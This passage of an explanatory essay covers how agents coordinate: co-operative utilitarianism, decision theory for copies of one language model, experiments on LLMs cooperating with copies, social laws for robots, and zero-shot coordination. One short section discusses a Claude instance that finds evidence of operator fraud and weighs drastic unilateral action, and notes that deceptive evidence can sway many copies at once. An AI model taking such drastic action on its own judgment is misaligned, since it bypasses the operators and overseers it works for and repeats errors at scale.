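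Reasoning as members of a group does change what agents need to know. An act-utilitarian Whiff needs to predict what Poof will do, while a co-operative Whiff needs to know that Poof is willing to co-operate, understands the situation, judges the other agents correctly and will act on his own conclusions. As the blogger says in the comments on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, if two agents each know only that the other satisfies co-operative utilitarianism, both will certainly push, whereas two act-utilitarians who know only that the other is an act-utilitarian might not.

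This is a real advantage, but the condition is demanding. To know that Poof satisfies the theory, Whiff must know that Poof will get everything right, including his judgement of Whiff. If Whiff knows only that Poof is trying to satisfy it, he must estimate probabilities again. Suppose he thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that Poof will count him as a partner and push. He needs 37.5 per cent to justify pushing, so the sensible choice is to hold back. Two willing agents with these doubts would both hold back and get 6.

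A commenter on a LessWrong repost of *Co-operative Utilitarianism* objected to judging a theory by the agents who happen to do what it recommends. He argued that if you are choosing a theory to follow all the time, you should look at agents who work out what it recommends and then do it, because other agents will form expectations about them and act accordingly. The blogger answered that he wanted to know which moral theory best expresses the core idea of consequentialism, but he agreed that following a theory matters and that merely conforming to it is not enough. The commenter's test seems more useful to designers of agents, since they choose how the agents will decide and can't choose each act for them.

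### What the procedure costs

Working out who is willing to co-operate takes time. A commenter on the original post imagined a button that works too briefly for agents to do this. Co-operative utilitarians would always be too late, whereas act-utilitarians would at least have a chance of pushing together. The blogger replied on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* that the co-operators' way of thinking has left them with fewer options, rather than leading them to pick a worse option over a better one. He also pointed out that a true belief may not need a long investigation. These replies may protect the theory, but agents who need time to investigate would still miss the deadline.

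Regan's definition of adaptability counts the results of the acts that agents choose but ignores any other effects of how they choose them. Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, thinks this is a serious fault. In an example he adapts from Regan's book, a mad telepath will blow up Macy's, the department store, if an agent uses the co-operative procedure. Co-operative utilitarianism requires the agent to use it anyway, and Portmore doubts that a theory with this result is consequentialist.

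As Portmore presents it, Regan's defence is that no theory can avoid every case of this kind. Whiff and Poof can both follow a theory that evaluates only acts and still get only 6. If a theory requires anything more than acts, a telepath could punish agents for meeting that extra requirement. Regan also shows that no theory could guarantee its followers the best results if those results included the effects of following the theory itself.

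Portmore accepts the point about theories that judge only acts, but replies that a theory could require the procedure only when using it would do more good than harm. He allows that such a theory might have problems of its own. One such problem is that Whiff might decide that the procedure was worth using in a particular case while Poof decided that it was not. They would then need some way to coordinate on whether to use it.

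Portmore's other objection, taken from a 1984 review of Regan's book, is that people can't have a duty to do what they are unable to do. A small boy might be able to push a button but unable to form any belief about the best pattern of behaviour for a group. Co-operative utilitarianism requires him to form a correct one, which Portmore finds absurd. The objection also seems to apply to capable agents that lack the necessary evidence, since they could meet the requirement only by luck.

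### Treating others as partners or as weather

Portmore looks for a position between two extremes. One is to treat other people's acts like the path of a hurricane, which you predict and work around. The other is to always rely on them to do their part in the best plan. He thinks the right attitude depends on how much control you have.

Treating every choice as a fixed circumstance is a mistake even when only one person is involved. Portmore describes a driver stuck behind a slow truck who has angrily decided to ram it. The best thing she could do is accelerate and change lanes, which would get her to work on time and save her job. But if she takes it as given that she will steer straight ahead, she should conclude that she ought not to accelerate. It is strange for her to take her own steering as given, because she could change her mind about ramming the truck.

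Always relying on others goes wrong in Portmore's Buttons case, which has the same payoffs as the first case of Whiff and Poof. The agents, Coop and Uncoop, belong to a species whose members have a letter C on their foreheads whenever they want everyone to co-operate. Coop will push only if he sees a C on Uncoop's forehead. Uncoop doesn't want to co-operate and won't push under any circumstances. The best pattern is still for both to push, but Portmore thinks it would be absurd for Coop to push for that reason. It would be like taking an evacuation route that is safe only if the hurricane turns north, when you know it will turn south.

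Uncoop, by contrast, can bring about the best result. If he wanted to co-operate, the C would appear and Coop would push. But if he pushed only because his commanding officer had ordered him to, the C would not appear, Coop would hold back, and they would get 0. Under a theory that judges only acts, Uncoop should even hold back, because Coop is going to.

Portmore therefore proposes attitude-consequentialism, on which your basic duty is to have the beliefs, desires and intentions you have good enough reason to have, as far as you can. You ought to do an act if you would do it if you had those attitudes. Since mutual co-operation would produce the most good, Uncoop has decisive reason to want it. Given that desire, the best thing for him to intend is to push, so he ought to push. Coop, who can't change Uncoop's mind, ought to hold back.

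The solution relies on the letter C, which lets Coop see that Uncoop is willing and respond to it. Whiff and Poof have no such sign. If Poof is going to hold back and Whiff can't influence him, Portmore's test seems to require Whiff to hold back too, even if both want to co-operate. The same is true of Poof, so both can pass the test and get only 6. Regan's theory excludes that outcome without any visible sign of willingness, but only by requiring each agent to be right about the other.

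## Does it help that the agents are copies of one model?

An agent should be able to predict another agent more accurately if the other is a copy of itself. Suppose Whiff and Poof are two instances of one language model. Neither can see the other's choice, but each can consider whether the other will probably reason the same way.

### What copies share

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any text. All instances of a model have the same weights, so they have the same habits and blind spots, and their choices tend to vary together. Similarly, two pocket calculators of the same make give the same answer to the same sum because they have the same circuits. Choices are correlated in this sense if they vary together because the agents share weights, training or reasoning, though neither choice causes the other.

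Instances can still differ in their instructions, the text they have read and the tools they can use. Even the same prompt can lead to different answers, because a model usually picks each next piece of text at random, according to the probabilities it gives the options. Agents rarely meet an exact copy of themselves. According to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, exact copies need the same underlying model, instructions and surrounding software, and even the same quantization, which means rounding the weights to make a model cheaper to run.

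In the file-format case, the two agents have different inputs because each gets a different half of the data. If A's half consists of nested records and B's of plain tables, A may choose JSON and B may choose CSV. The merge then fails even though both agents applied the same sensible reasoning.

Agents can also be correlated without being copies. Kundu and colleagues point out that developers train different models on overlapping data, and that researchers have found striking similarities between models from different companies, including in the errors they make.

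### Matching and splitting up

Identical agents with identical inputs and no randomness always do the same thing, so in the first case of Whiff and Poof they will never get 0, but they may get 6 instead of 10. For example, if training has taught the model to avoid pushing buttons, neither instance will ever push.

When a job needs only one agent, copies of one model always collide by making the same choice, unless something distinguishes them, such as different names in their prompts.

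Randomness makes it harder for agents to match and easier for them to split up. Suppose a model saves its output as JSON 90 per cent of the time and in one other format the rest of the time. Two instances that sample independently will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. If the operator turns the randomness off, they will always match. If the job required two different formats, the same instances would succeed 18 per cent of the time with randomness and never without it.

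An instance can also learn something about its copies from its own choice. Suppose it knows that its model strongly favours one format, choosing it 90 per cent of the time, but has no idea which. Before it chooses, it should put the chance that the other instance will save JSON at 50 per cent. If it then chooses JSON, that is evidence that the model favours JSON, and the chance rises to 82 per cent. But if it already knew that the model favoured JSON, it would learn nothing new about the other instance from its own choice, because the remaining variation is independent between instances.

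### "What I choose, my copy will choose"

On a bolder argument, this evidence is a reason to choose one act over another. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that agents who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same answer, so each should compare only the outcomes in which they all act alike. He called this superrationality. Whiff would compare 10 with 6 and push. Regan rejected a similar argument because Poof need not be disposed to match Whiff, but if Poof is a copy, Whiff at least has a reason to expect a match.

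The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test. Suppose each suspect serves one year if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, that one goes free and the other serves four years. If a suspect is certain the other will choose as she does, she expects one year if she stays silent and three if she informs. If the probability that they choose alike is *r*, she expects 4 − 3*r* years on average if she stays silent and 3*r* if she informs, so silence is better when *r* is above two thirds.

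Kundu and colleagues associate this reasoning with evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the results an agent should expect, given that it does the act. Causal decision theory, which David Lewis defended in 1981, counts only what the act brings about. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but holding the needle still doesn't prevent the storm. Likewise, one suspect's silence can't make the other stay silent. If the other will stay silent with probability *q*, the first can expect to serve 4 − 3*q* years by staying silent and 3 − 3*q* by informing, so informing shortens her expected sentence by one year whatever *q* is.

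An evidential reasoner can reply that two copies who accept the causal argument both inform and serve three years each, while two who reject it stay silent and serve one. The causal theorist can answer that if the other suspect is going to inform, staying silent only adds a fourth year. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

The disagreement has less effect on agents that share a goal. In the first case of Whiff and Poof, a causal reasoner who notices that he is inclined to push has evidence that his copy is too, so pushing is best even by the causal standard. The same reasoning applies if he is inclined to hold back. Copies who reason causally can therefore end up either both pushing or both holding back, whereas evidential reasoning favours the better of these two outcomes.

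Kundu and colleagues connect the two approaches with a number, *b*, which is the likelihood that if one agent switches strategy, the other makes the same switch instead of keeping its current one. They call a shared strategy a similarity equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by switching, given *b*. When *b* is 0, the similarity equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria in which all agents use the same strategy, and when *b* is 1, the only similarity equilibrium is the best strategy for everyone to share.

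Suppose Whiff and Poof both hold back and get 6. Whiff should expect 10*b* from pushing, which is more than 6 once *b* is above 0.6, so the worse match is then no longer stable. In the role-splitting version, even perfect similarity (*b* equal to 1) doesn't get them the 4 they could have by taking different roles, because the best strategy they can share is to randomise as Smart proposed.

Kundu and colleagues prove that, for *n* agents that are equally similar but not identical, a similarity equilibrium falls short of the best shared strategy by at most 1 − *b*^(*n* − 1) times the gap between an agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs. This limit rises with *n*, so small differences between copies can matter a lot in a large group. If *b* is 0.95, the limit is 5 per cent of that gap for two agents and 37 per cent for ten.

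### How this differs from following a rule

A superrational agent and one that follows the rule "push" may do the same thing, but they depend on different facts. Harsanyi's rule-utilitarian assumes that everyone who shares his morality will use the same strategy. A superrational agent predicts that the others will choose as it does, and needs evidence that they are similar to it.

Two agents built on unrelated models can both follow an operator's rule, such as "push", however differently they reason. Superrationality helps them little, because neither can infer much about the other from its own choice. Two copies of one model can use superrationality without a rule, a precedent, a promise or any other instruction, provided they know that they are copies.

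An agent that follows a rule unconditionally does badly when its partner ignores the rule, while a superrational agent does badly when it overestimates how similar its partner is to itself. A rule can also give agents different roles by name, a solution that an agent will never find if it only compares "we all push" with "we all hold back."

### Choosing for every instance at once

An instance could ask which policy every instance of its model should follow, rather than which act it should choose itself. A policy links each possible input to an act. In the file-format case, "use the format that suits your half" is a bad policy because the halves may suit different formats. "Save JSON whatever your half looks like" is a good one, even if CSV would suit one half better.

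This resembles functional decision theory, which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2018 paper. Kundu and colleagues cite it for the idea that copies' acts may be logically linked rather than merely correlated. If the instances carry out the same computation, they all get the same result, so each should choose as if it were settling that result for all of them. A causal theorist would accept this reasoning for a developer, who causes what all the instances do by training the model, but a single running instance has no such influence over the others.

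A developer can also ask a model to think in terms of policies without settling this dispute. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to look for the best response to all of them. Anthropic says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices" because so many people with different needs write to it.

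One of Anthropic's examples is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to combine. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use its help to harm others.

That passage's argument is about the variety of users, and it would apply even if a single instance answered them one by one. An instance that knows nothing about its user could usually reach the same verdict by considering that user alone, since one harmful user in 1,000 is a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. Thinking about policies changes the verdict only when the effects of the answers depend on one another. For example, if 1,000 people each ask for a quiet bar and every instance recommends the same one, the bar will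 be crowded.

Anthropic gives several examples of such combined effects. A user may split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A lie that seems kind in one conversation could weaken trust in Claude across many others, which is close to what Harsanyi called the expectation effect. If Claude nudges many people towards its own opinions, it could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

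### How models play against themselves

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested whether models reach good outcomes when they play against copies of themselves. It matched 2,009 scenarios from a collection of AI risks, such as arms races and election manipulation, to six standard games with two players and two options each. Fifteen frontier models, the most advanced at the time, each answered once as "Alice" and once as "Bob", with no communication between the two.

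The pairs reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from random choice. The rate was 80 per cent in Chicken, where two drivers head for a crash and each hopes the other will swerve, and 44 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt stated the payoffs as numbers, models reached Nash equilibria 6.2 percentage points more often and the highest total payoff 4.1 points less often.

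The figure of 62 per cent may slightly overstate how well the models coordinate. In a game like the file-format case, two of the four outcomes are equally good, so agents that toss coins succeed half the time. Copies also tend to favour the same option, so a model tested against itself can seem better at matching than it would be with an unfamiliar agent. The results show that copies often do well together, but they can't show how much of this comes from good reasoning about the other player.

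Kundu and colleagues came closer to testing this by telling models how similar they were to their partner. They used nine models and five games, though their main results come from the prisoner's dilemma. A prompt gave the model a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent, in steps of 10, and each model made ten decisions at each level. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o informed almost every time, or *defected*, as game theorists say. The score then affected the models very differently:

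| Model | How often it cooperated as the score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0%, always at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falling to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

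The models' written reasoning suggests that the philosophical dispute helps explain these differences. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, and so defected, as causal decision theory recommends. Others treated the score as the probability that their partner would make the same choice as them. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. The models rarely mentioned the good of both players, and mostly seem to have cooperated because they thought it would benefit them.

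Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. If that trend continues, copies of future models may cooperate more readily, though models' stated attitudes are weaker evidence of this than their choices in games.

Even models that use the score in an evidential way can draw different conclusions from it, because they also have to decide what their partner will do if it doesn't choose as they do. Most assumed that it would defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the prison terms used above, silence is better on the first assumption if the score is above one third, and on the second only if it is above two thirds. Two agents with a score of 50 per cent could therefore choose differently.

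The similarity signal was also less reliable than the smooth rise in cooperation suggests. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some runs when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure in terms of differences. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

In further experiments, Kundu and colleagues based the similarity scores on how alike the models' answers were on existing tests, on topics such as moral dilemmas and science. The choice of test made little difference to cooperation, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. Models cooperated more consistently when they judged the similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning. But Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that they tended to overestimate their similarity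 to other models.

This is a serious problem for agents that rely on superrationality. Evidence of similarity justifies cooperation only if the agents tend to choose alike. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless number has no such evidence and could lose badly to a partner that defects. Agents with the same goal have less to fear from exploitation, but false confidence can hurt them too. In the first case of Whiff and Poof, an agent that pushes because it wrongly takes its partner for a copy may push alone, and they get 0.

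### One mistake, made everywhere

Anthropic discusses a case in which Claude, while working on a task, finds evidence that an operator is running a huge financial fraud. Anthropic wants Claude to be slow to act alone, partly because its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". Misleading evidence that persuades one instance to do something drastic will probably persuade others too, and someone who has found a way to deceive one instance can use it again.

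The table uses the five agents from the unilateralist's curse, each with a 0.1 probability of wrongly approving a harmful act, to show the effect of correlated errors. It compares agents whose errors are independent with copies that have the same evidence and always make the same errors.

| Chance that | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| at least one agent gets it wrong | 41% | 10% |
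| all five get it wrong | 0.001% | 10% |
| a majority vote gets it wrong | less than 1% | 10% |

If one agent is enough to do all the damage, as with the sulphate particles, copies are safer than independent agents, because five copies are no more likely to produce a mistake than one. But if each agent adds its own damage, the average harm is the same for copies and independent agents, and the copies all do their damage together. An operator gains nothing by asking four more copies to check the first, since they all give the same verdict.

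Real copies fall somewhere between these two columns, because their contexts and random choices differ. An operator can make errors less alike by giving the copies different evidence or by using another developer's model as a check. Using another developer's model may help less than it seems to, because researchers have found similar errors in models from different companies. Shared weights make faults easier to fix, since a developer who finds a fault in one instance can retrain the model and correct it in all of them.

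## How are common rules designed into artificial agents?

Copies of one model can choose differently when their inputs or random choices differ, and agents from different developers have even less basis for making the same choice. To coordinate them, a designer can give every agent the same rule before any of them starts work. Researchers worked out several ways to do this for robots in the 1990s.

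### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) mentions a project to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford University, with members of the department each programming their own. If one programmer wrote all the programs, that person would have to foresee every way the robots could interfere with one another, and rewrite the programs whenever a robot joined or left. If the robots settled each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by asking a central controller, they might spend nearly all their time doing so.

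Shoham and Tennenholtz propose an intermediate approach, the *social law*, which forbids some actions in some situations. Each programmer obeys the law and assumes that the others will too. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on. This law rules out some routes, but the robots can still choose where to go and in what order.

They test the idea on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Robots receive destinations at random times and must reach them without two robots occupying the same point at once.

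If the robots can't sense one another at all, the simplest law is that they all move constantly around one fixed loop that passes through every point. Since they travel at the same speed, robots that start at different points never collide. But a robot whose destination is just behind it has to go almost all the way round, which takes 9,999 steps on a grid with 100 rows and 100 columns.

Robots that can sense others one grid point away can follow a better law. It divides the grid into large blocks separated by one-way streets. Robots move right along odd rows and left along even ones, and down odd columns and up even ones. The robot that arrives first at a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Each junction is a role-splitting game, and this rule settles it by a difference both robots can detect. Inside a block, robots follow a set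 path and pause at certain points.

A trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid then takes about *t* + 2*n*, if the grid has few robots for its size. A trip of 100 steps on the 100-by-100 grid would take roughly 300, ignoring smaller terms that matter less as the grid grows.

The designers could also have numbered the robots and let them move in turn. That would avoid collisions, but with 50 robots every trip could take 50 times as long, and someone would have to change the schedule whenever a robot joined.

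### Searching for a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz also ask whether a computer could find a good law by itself. In their model, a law is a list of pairs (*a*, *φ*), each of which forbids action *a* in any state where condition *φ* is true. For example, one pair might forbid a robot from entering a junction when another robot got there first.

A law affects what an agent can predict as well as what it may do. A driver turning left at a crossroads could crash if other drivers can do anything, but can count on completing the turn if they all obey the traffic rules.

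The designer chooses a set of states that every agent must be able to move between. Shoham and Tennenholtz call these "focal states", which are unrelated to Schelling's focal points. A law is *useful* if, for any two of these states, an agent has a lawful plan that will take it from one to the other whatever the other agents do within the law. A law that is too lax leaves agents uncertain of the results of their actions, while one that is too strict forbids actions they need. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent collisions between robots but would also keep them from reaching their destinations.

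The computer must find a useful law or report that none exists. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof translates a well-known logic puzzle into a problem of choosing laws. The puzzle is to determine whether each letter can be set to true or false so that every statement in a list is true, where each statement has the form "*x* or *y* or not *z*". In the translation, an agent must pass through one stage for each statement. It can use the action "*x*" to pass a stage only if the law forbids "not *x*", and it can use "not *x*" only if the law forbids "*x*". Choosing which actions to forbid therefore amounts to choosing which letters are true, and a law that lets the agent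 through every stage solves the puzzle. With 30 letters, there are more than a billion combinations.

The problem becomes tractable if the designer limits the number of moves available in each state and also requires that there are only a few focal states, that the plans between them are short, and that each plan always passes through the same sequence of states. If the designer drops any one of the last three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again, even with moves limited. The problem is also tractable if an agent's state breaks down into a few separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

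The hardness of finding a useful law matters less than it would for everyday planning, because a designer needs to find the law only once, before the agents start. People can also recognise some useful laws, such as keeping right on the road, without a search.

### When the agents have other aims

All these guarantees depend on every agent following the law, which Shoham and Tennenholtz assume. They leave open how much damage "rogue agents" could do. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, object that such agents obey only because someone built them to, not because they benefit. An agent with its own aims might do better by breaking the law while everyone else keeps it.

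Regan's proof removes part of this worry for agents that share a goal, since no agent can improve on the best joint result by changing its own act. The proof does not apply to robots that companies build to serve different customers.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, therefore adds a stability condition for agents that judge each option by its worst possible result. A law is stable only if no forbidden option would guarantee an agent more than the permitted ones do, assuming the other agent obeys. He treats a convention as a law that permits only one combination of actions.

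A law that only forbids some actions can be stable even when no convention assigning each agent a single action is. Suppose two robots each choose the north or south corridor. One gains a point if they choose the same corridor, and the other gains a point if they choose different ones. Either could also block both corridors, which would make each robot lose a point. Any convention that assigns corridors gives one robot a reason to switch. But a law that bans blocking and leaves the choice of corridor open is stable, because each robot gets at least zero points if it obeys and loses one if it blocks. Tennenholtz shows that some games have no stable law, and that finding a stable law is intractable in general.

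A designer can also make a rule impossible to break. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, call such a rule "regimented". Their example is a school that forbids parking at its entrance and puts up a barrier to prevent it. In the file-format case, the operator could regiment the rule "save JSON" by giving both agents a tool that can save only JSON. Regimentation works only where the designer controls the environment and knows in advance which acts to rule out.

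### Breaking ties by a fixed order

If a law permits several good combinations of actions, the agents must still choose among them. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, studies agents that share one measure of success and discusses conventions that a designer can impose to settle such ties. One convention sets a fixed order for the agents and another for the actions. Together these orders produce an ordered list of combinations, and each agent does its part in the first optimal one.

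Suppose robots A and B have to leave a room by different doors, north and south, and collide if they pick the same one.

1. Each robot works out the best combinations. There are two: A north and B south, or A south and B north.
2. The agreed order puts A before B, and north before south.
3. Each robot compares the combinations by A's act first. "A north, B south" comes first.
4. A goes north and B goes south.

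The robots coordinate without exchanging messages, but both must already know the same order of agents and the same order of acts, and each must know which robot it is. If A's list puts north first but B's puts south first, B expects A to go south, so B goes north and collides with A.

The robots must also agree on which combinations are optimal. Suppose a faulty reading leads A to value its north exit at 0.99 instead of 1. A no longer sees a tie, so it goes south. B still sees a tie and follows the list, so it goes south too. The designer could tell them to treat values that differ by less than 0.05 as equal, but then they could disagree about whether a difference close to 0.05 is under the limit.

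The method extends to long tasks. In a companion paper from the same year, *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, Boutilier explains that agents can calculate the long-run value of each combination of actions, then treat every state as a separate coordination problem. If they coordinate on an optimal combination in every state, their plan for the whole task is optimal. This assumes that every agent can see the current state.

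Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn a convention. In Boutilier's example, two agents each go left or right and succeed if they end up in the same place. Each starts by assuming the other is equally likely to go left or right, so it picks at random. It then counts the other's moves and matches whichever has been more common. If the agents match in the first round, they repeat that choice forever. If they don't, each expects the other to repeat its last move, so both switch and miss again. Each has then seen the other go left and right equally often, so they pick at random again. On average they miss twice before settling on one choice.

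Learning is harder when the agents see only where their partner ended up. Boutilier supposes that each agent slips 10 per cent of the time, going the opposite way from the one it intended. Two agents that both mean to go left then end up apart 18 per cent of the time, and neither can be sure what the other was trying to do. A run of slips can undo a working convention. Boutilier proposes that the agents rule out options using evidence available to all of them, and stop reconsidering once only one convention is left.

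### Planning for agents that see different things

In many tasks, each agent sees only part of the situation. The standard model of such a task is called a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, and the acts open to each;
- the possible states of the world, and the probability of each at the start;
- the probability of moving from one state to another, given what all the agents do;
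- the observations each agent may receive, and their probabilities; and
- a single score that all the agents share.

A policy specifies what an agent does after every sequence of observations it could make. A planner chooses the policies of all the agents together, before they start. Each agent then follows its own policy without seeing what the others observe.

The file-format case with unlike halves of data is a small example. Suppose each half is equally likely to contain nested records, which suit JSON, or plain tables, which suit CSV, independently of the other half. A successful merge scores 10 points, plus 1 for each half saved in the format that suits it, and a failed merge scores 0. If each agent picks the format that suits its own half, the formats match half the time and the average score is 6. If both agents always save JSON, the formats always match and on average one half is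 in the format that suits it, so the average score is 11.

The agents should therefore ignore what they see unless the halves are usually of the same kind. If the halves match with probability *r*, choosing by sight is worth 12*r*, which is more than 11 only when *r* is above about 0.92. To work this out, an agent has to consider the other agent's policy and what that agent is likely to see, as well as its own half of the data.

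Finding the best plan quickly becomes very hard because the number of policies grows so fast. The following table assumes two agents, each with two possible acts and two possible observations before every decision:

| Decisions by each agent | Policies for one agent | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 16,384 | about 268 million |
| 4 | about 1.07 billion | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

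A planner can discard many of these pairs without testing them, but the problem remains hard. An agent working alone could reduce everything it has seen to probabilities for the state of the world. In a team, it also needs to track what the others may have seen and how they would respond, so it can't discard as much of its history. Finding an optimal plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete even with two agents. This class of problems is provably harder than the one that contains the search for a social law, and no method can solve every problem in it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In practice, designers of large systems settle for approximate plans or train the agents by trial and error.

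### Partners that trained apart

Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself and adjusts its behaviour to raise the shared score. Agents trained this way may perform perfectly together but fail with other partners.

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten identical levers and score a point if they pull the same one. An agent trained by playing with copies of itself, known as self-play, might settle on lever 3 because its copies do too. Another developer's agent might settle on lever 8 for the same reason. If each training run ends up on a random lever, two agents from separate runs have a one in ten chance of matching. *Zero-shot coordination* means succeeding with a partner the agent has never trained or played with.

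In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced a training method called Other-Play. It uses a game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and scores unchanged. During training, the method randomly relabels one partner's options using these symmetries, and the agent learns the strategy that does best on average across all the relabellings.

Suppose nine levers give 1 point each and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained in self-play will usually choose one of the nine. Under Other-Play, the partner's "lever 3" could be any of those nine, so choosing one of them is worth 1/9 of a point on average, or about 0.11. Relabelling never changes which lever gives 0.9, so choosing the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train separately with this method therefore both pull the tenth lever.

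If the agents shared an ordered list of the levers, they would do better, because both would pull the first lever on it and get the full point. But Other-Play is meant for partners that know the same game and have no common names for its parts, so they would have no such list. The tenth lever works much like one of Schelling's focal points, except that the agents find it by calculation.

The result depends on which relabellings are allowed. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) discusses a two-round game with ten levers and compares its approach with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. Their theory allows the levers to be relabelled separately in each round, because the score in one round doesn't depend on the other. An agent that treats all such options alike must choose each lever with equal probability in both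 rounds.

That seems too strict if the agents can see what happened in the first round. If both pulled the same lever, they would naturally pull it again, which they can do if each lever keeps its identity between rounds. If they pulled different levers, they could both pull player one's lever next, or both pull player two's. These two rules are equally good, and averaging over the names of the levers doesn't decide between them, so agents trained separately could still learn incompatible rules.

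Researchers have often tested these methods on Hanabi, a co-operative card game. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the group tries to play cards of each colour in order from one to five. Players can give a limited number of hints, each identifying another player's cards of one colour or number. The highest possible score is 25.

Self-play agents tend to invent codes. A hint about red cards might come to mean "discard your oldest card", regardless of the hint's literal meaning. Such agents came close to a perfect score with their training partners but often did very badly with agents from other training runs. Other-Play considerably improved scores with these unfamiliar partners. It swaps the colours at random, which prevents codes in which red means one thing and blue another. But a code in which *any* colour hint means "discard your oldest card" is still possible, because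 it works the same way after the colours are swapped.

Hu and colleagues proposed off-belief learning in 2021 to deal with codes like this. An agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had followed a fixed basic policy, such as choosing at random, but plans its own future moves assuming that both will play well from then on. If the agent treats a hint about red cards as random, it learns only which cards are red, so the hint can't become a secret instruction.

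The method can then build conventions in stages. Agents that have learned to use hints literally will often point out cards that are ready to play. At the next stage, an agent assumes that hints come from such a partner, so it infers that a hinted card is probably playable. Separate training runs tend to reach the same conventions because they start from the same basic policy and go through the same stages. In Hanabi, agents trained this way did almost as well with partners from other runs as with their own.

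Off-belief learning offers a way to avoid Hodgson's circle, in which the meaning of a message depends on how each side expects the other to interpret it. Its first stage fixes an interpretation that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. But developers have to choose the same basic policy and number of stages, so they still need a shared rule about how to train their agents.

### Rules in ordinary language

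An operator can give language models a rule by writing it in their prompts. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes systems such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which people write a profile setting out each agent's role. The profiles keep agents to specialised tasks, much as a social law would, but nobody has to list every state and action in advance.

Written rules can cover situations that the designer didn't foresee. An agent told to "leave the shared folder tidy for the others" can apply the instruction to a type of file that nobody mentioned. People can also read and revise the rule, and models from different developers can follow it without common training.

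Two agents may understand a rule written in ordinary language differently. Bădică and colleagues note that ordinary language is ambiguous, a problem that earlier agent systems tried to avoid by using formal languages. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, the condition *φ* is either true or false in each state, but a written rule such as "don't edit a file that another agent is using" doesn't specify exactly when its condition is met. One agent may think a file is in use only while it is open, and another until the task is finished. Even "save JSON" could mean writing one long list or a separate record on each line, and a program that expects one format may reject the other.

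A rule in a prompt also applies only to the agents that receive it. Bădică and colleagues explain that telling a language model a fact affects only the current session, whereas adding a rule to a traditional knowledge base makes a lasting change. An operator who changes "save JSON" to "save CSV" has to update every running agent at once, or some will still have the old rule.

Written roles may also have less effect than an operator hopes. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Unlike Whiff and Poof, they had a forum to talk in. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of teams, such as programming, artistic direction and testing, and some had one agent as chief executive to assign the work. All the games were bad, and the kind of prompt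 made little difference.

The choice of model mattered more. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often proposed conflicting code changes and then abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted changes with a good deal of work on shared files. Anthropic averaged these measurements over the three prompts, so they can't show whether clear roles helped with some part of the work even though the finished games were no better.

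A rule can be more effective if it refers to something that already differs between the agents. In an early version of the same experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their "branch", or separate line of work, the same name. A rule like "choose a sensible name" could easily produce that result, whereas "begin the name with your agent number" would give 30 different names. Like Boutilier's convention, this rule works only if each agent knows its own number.

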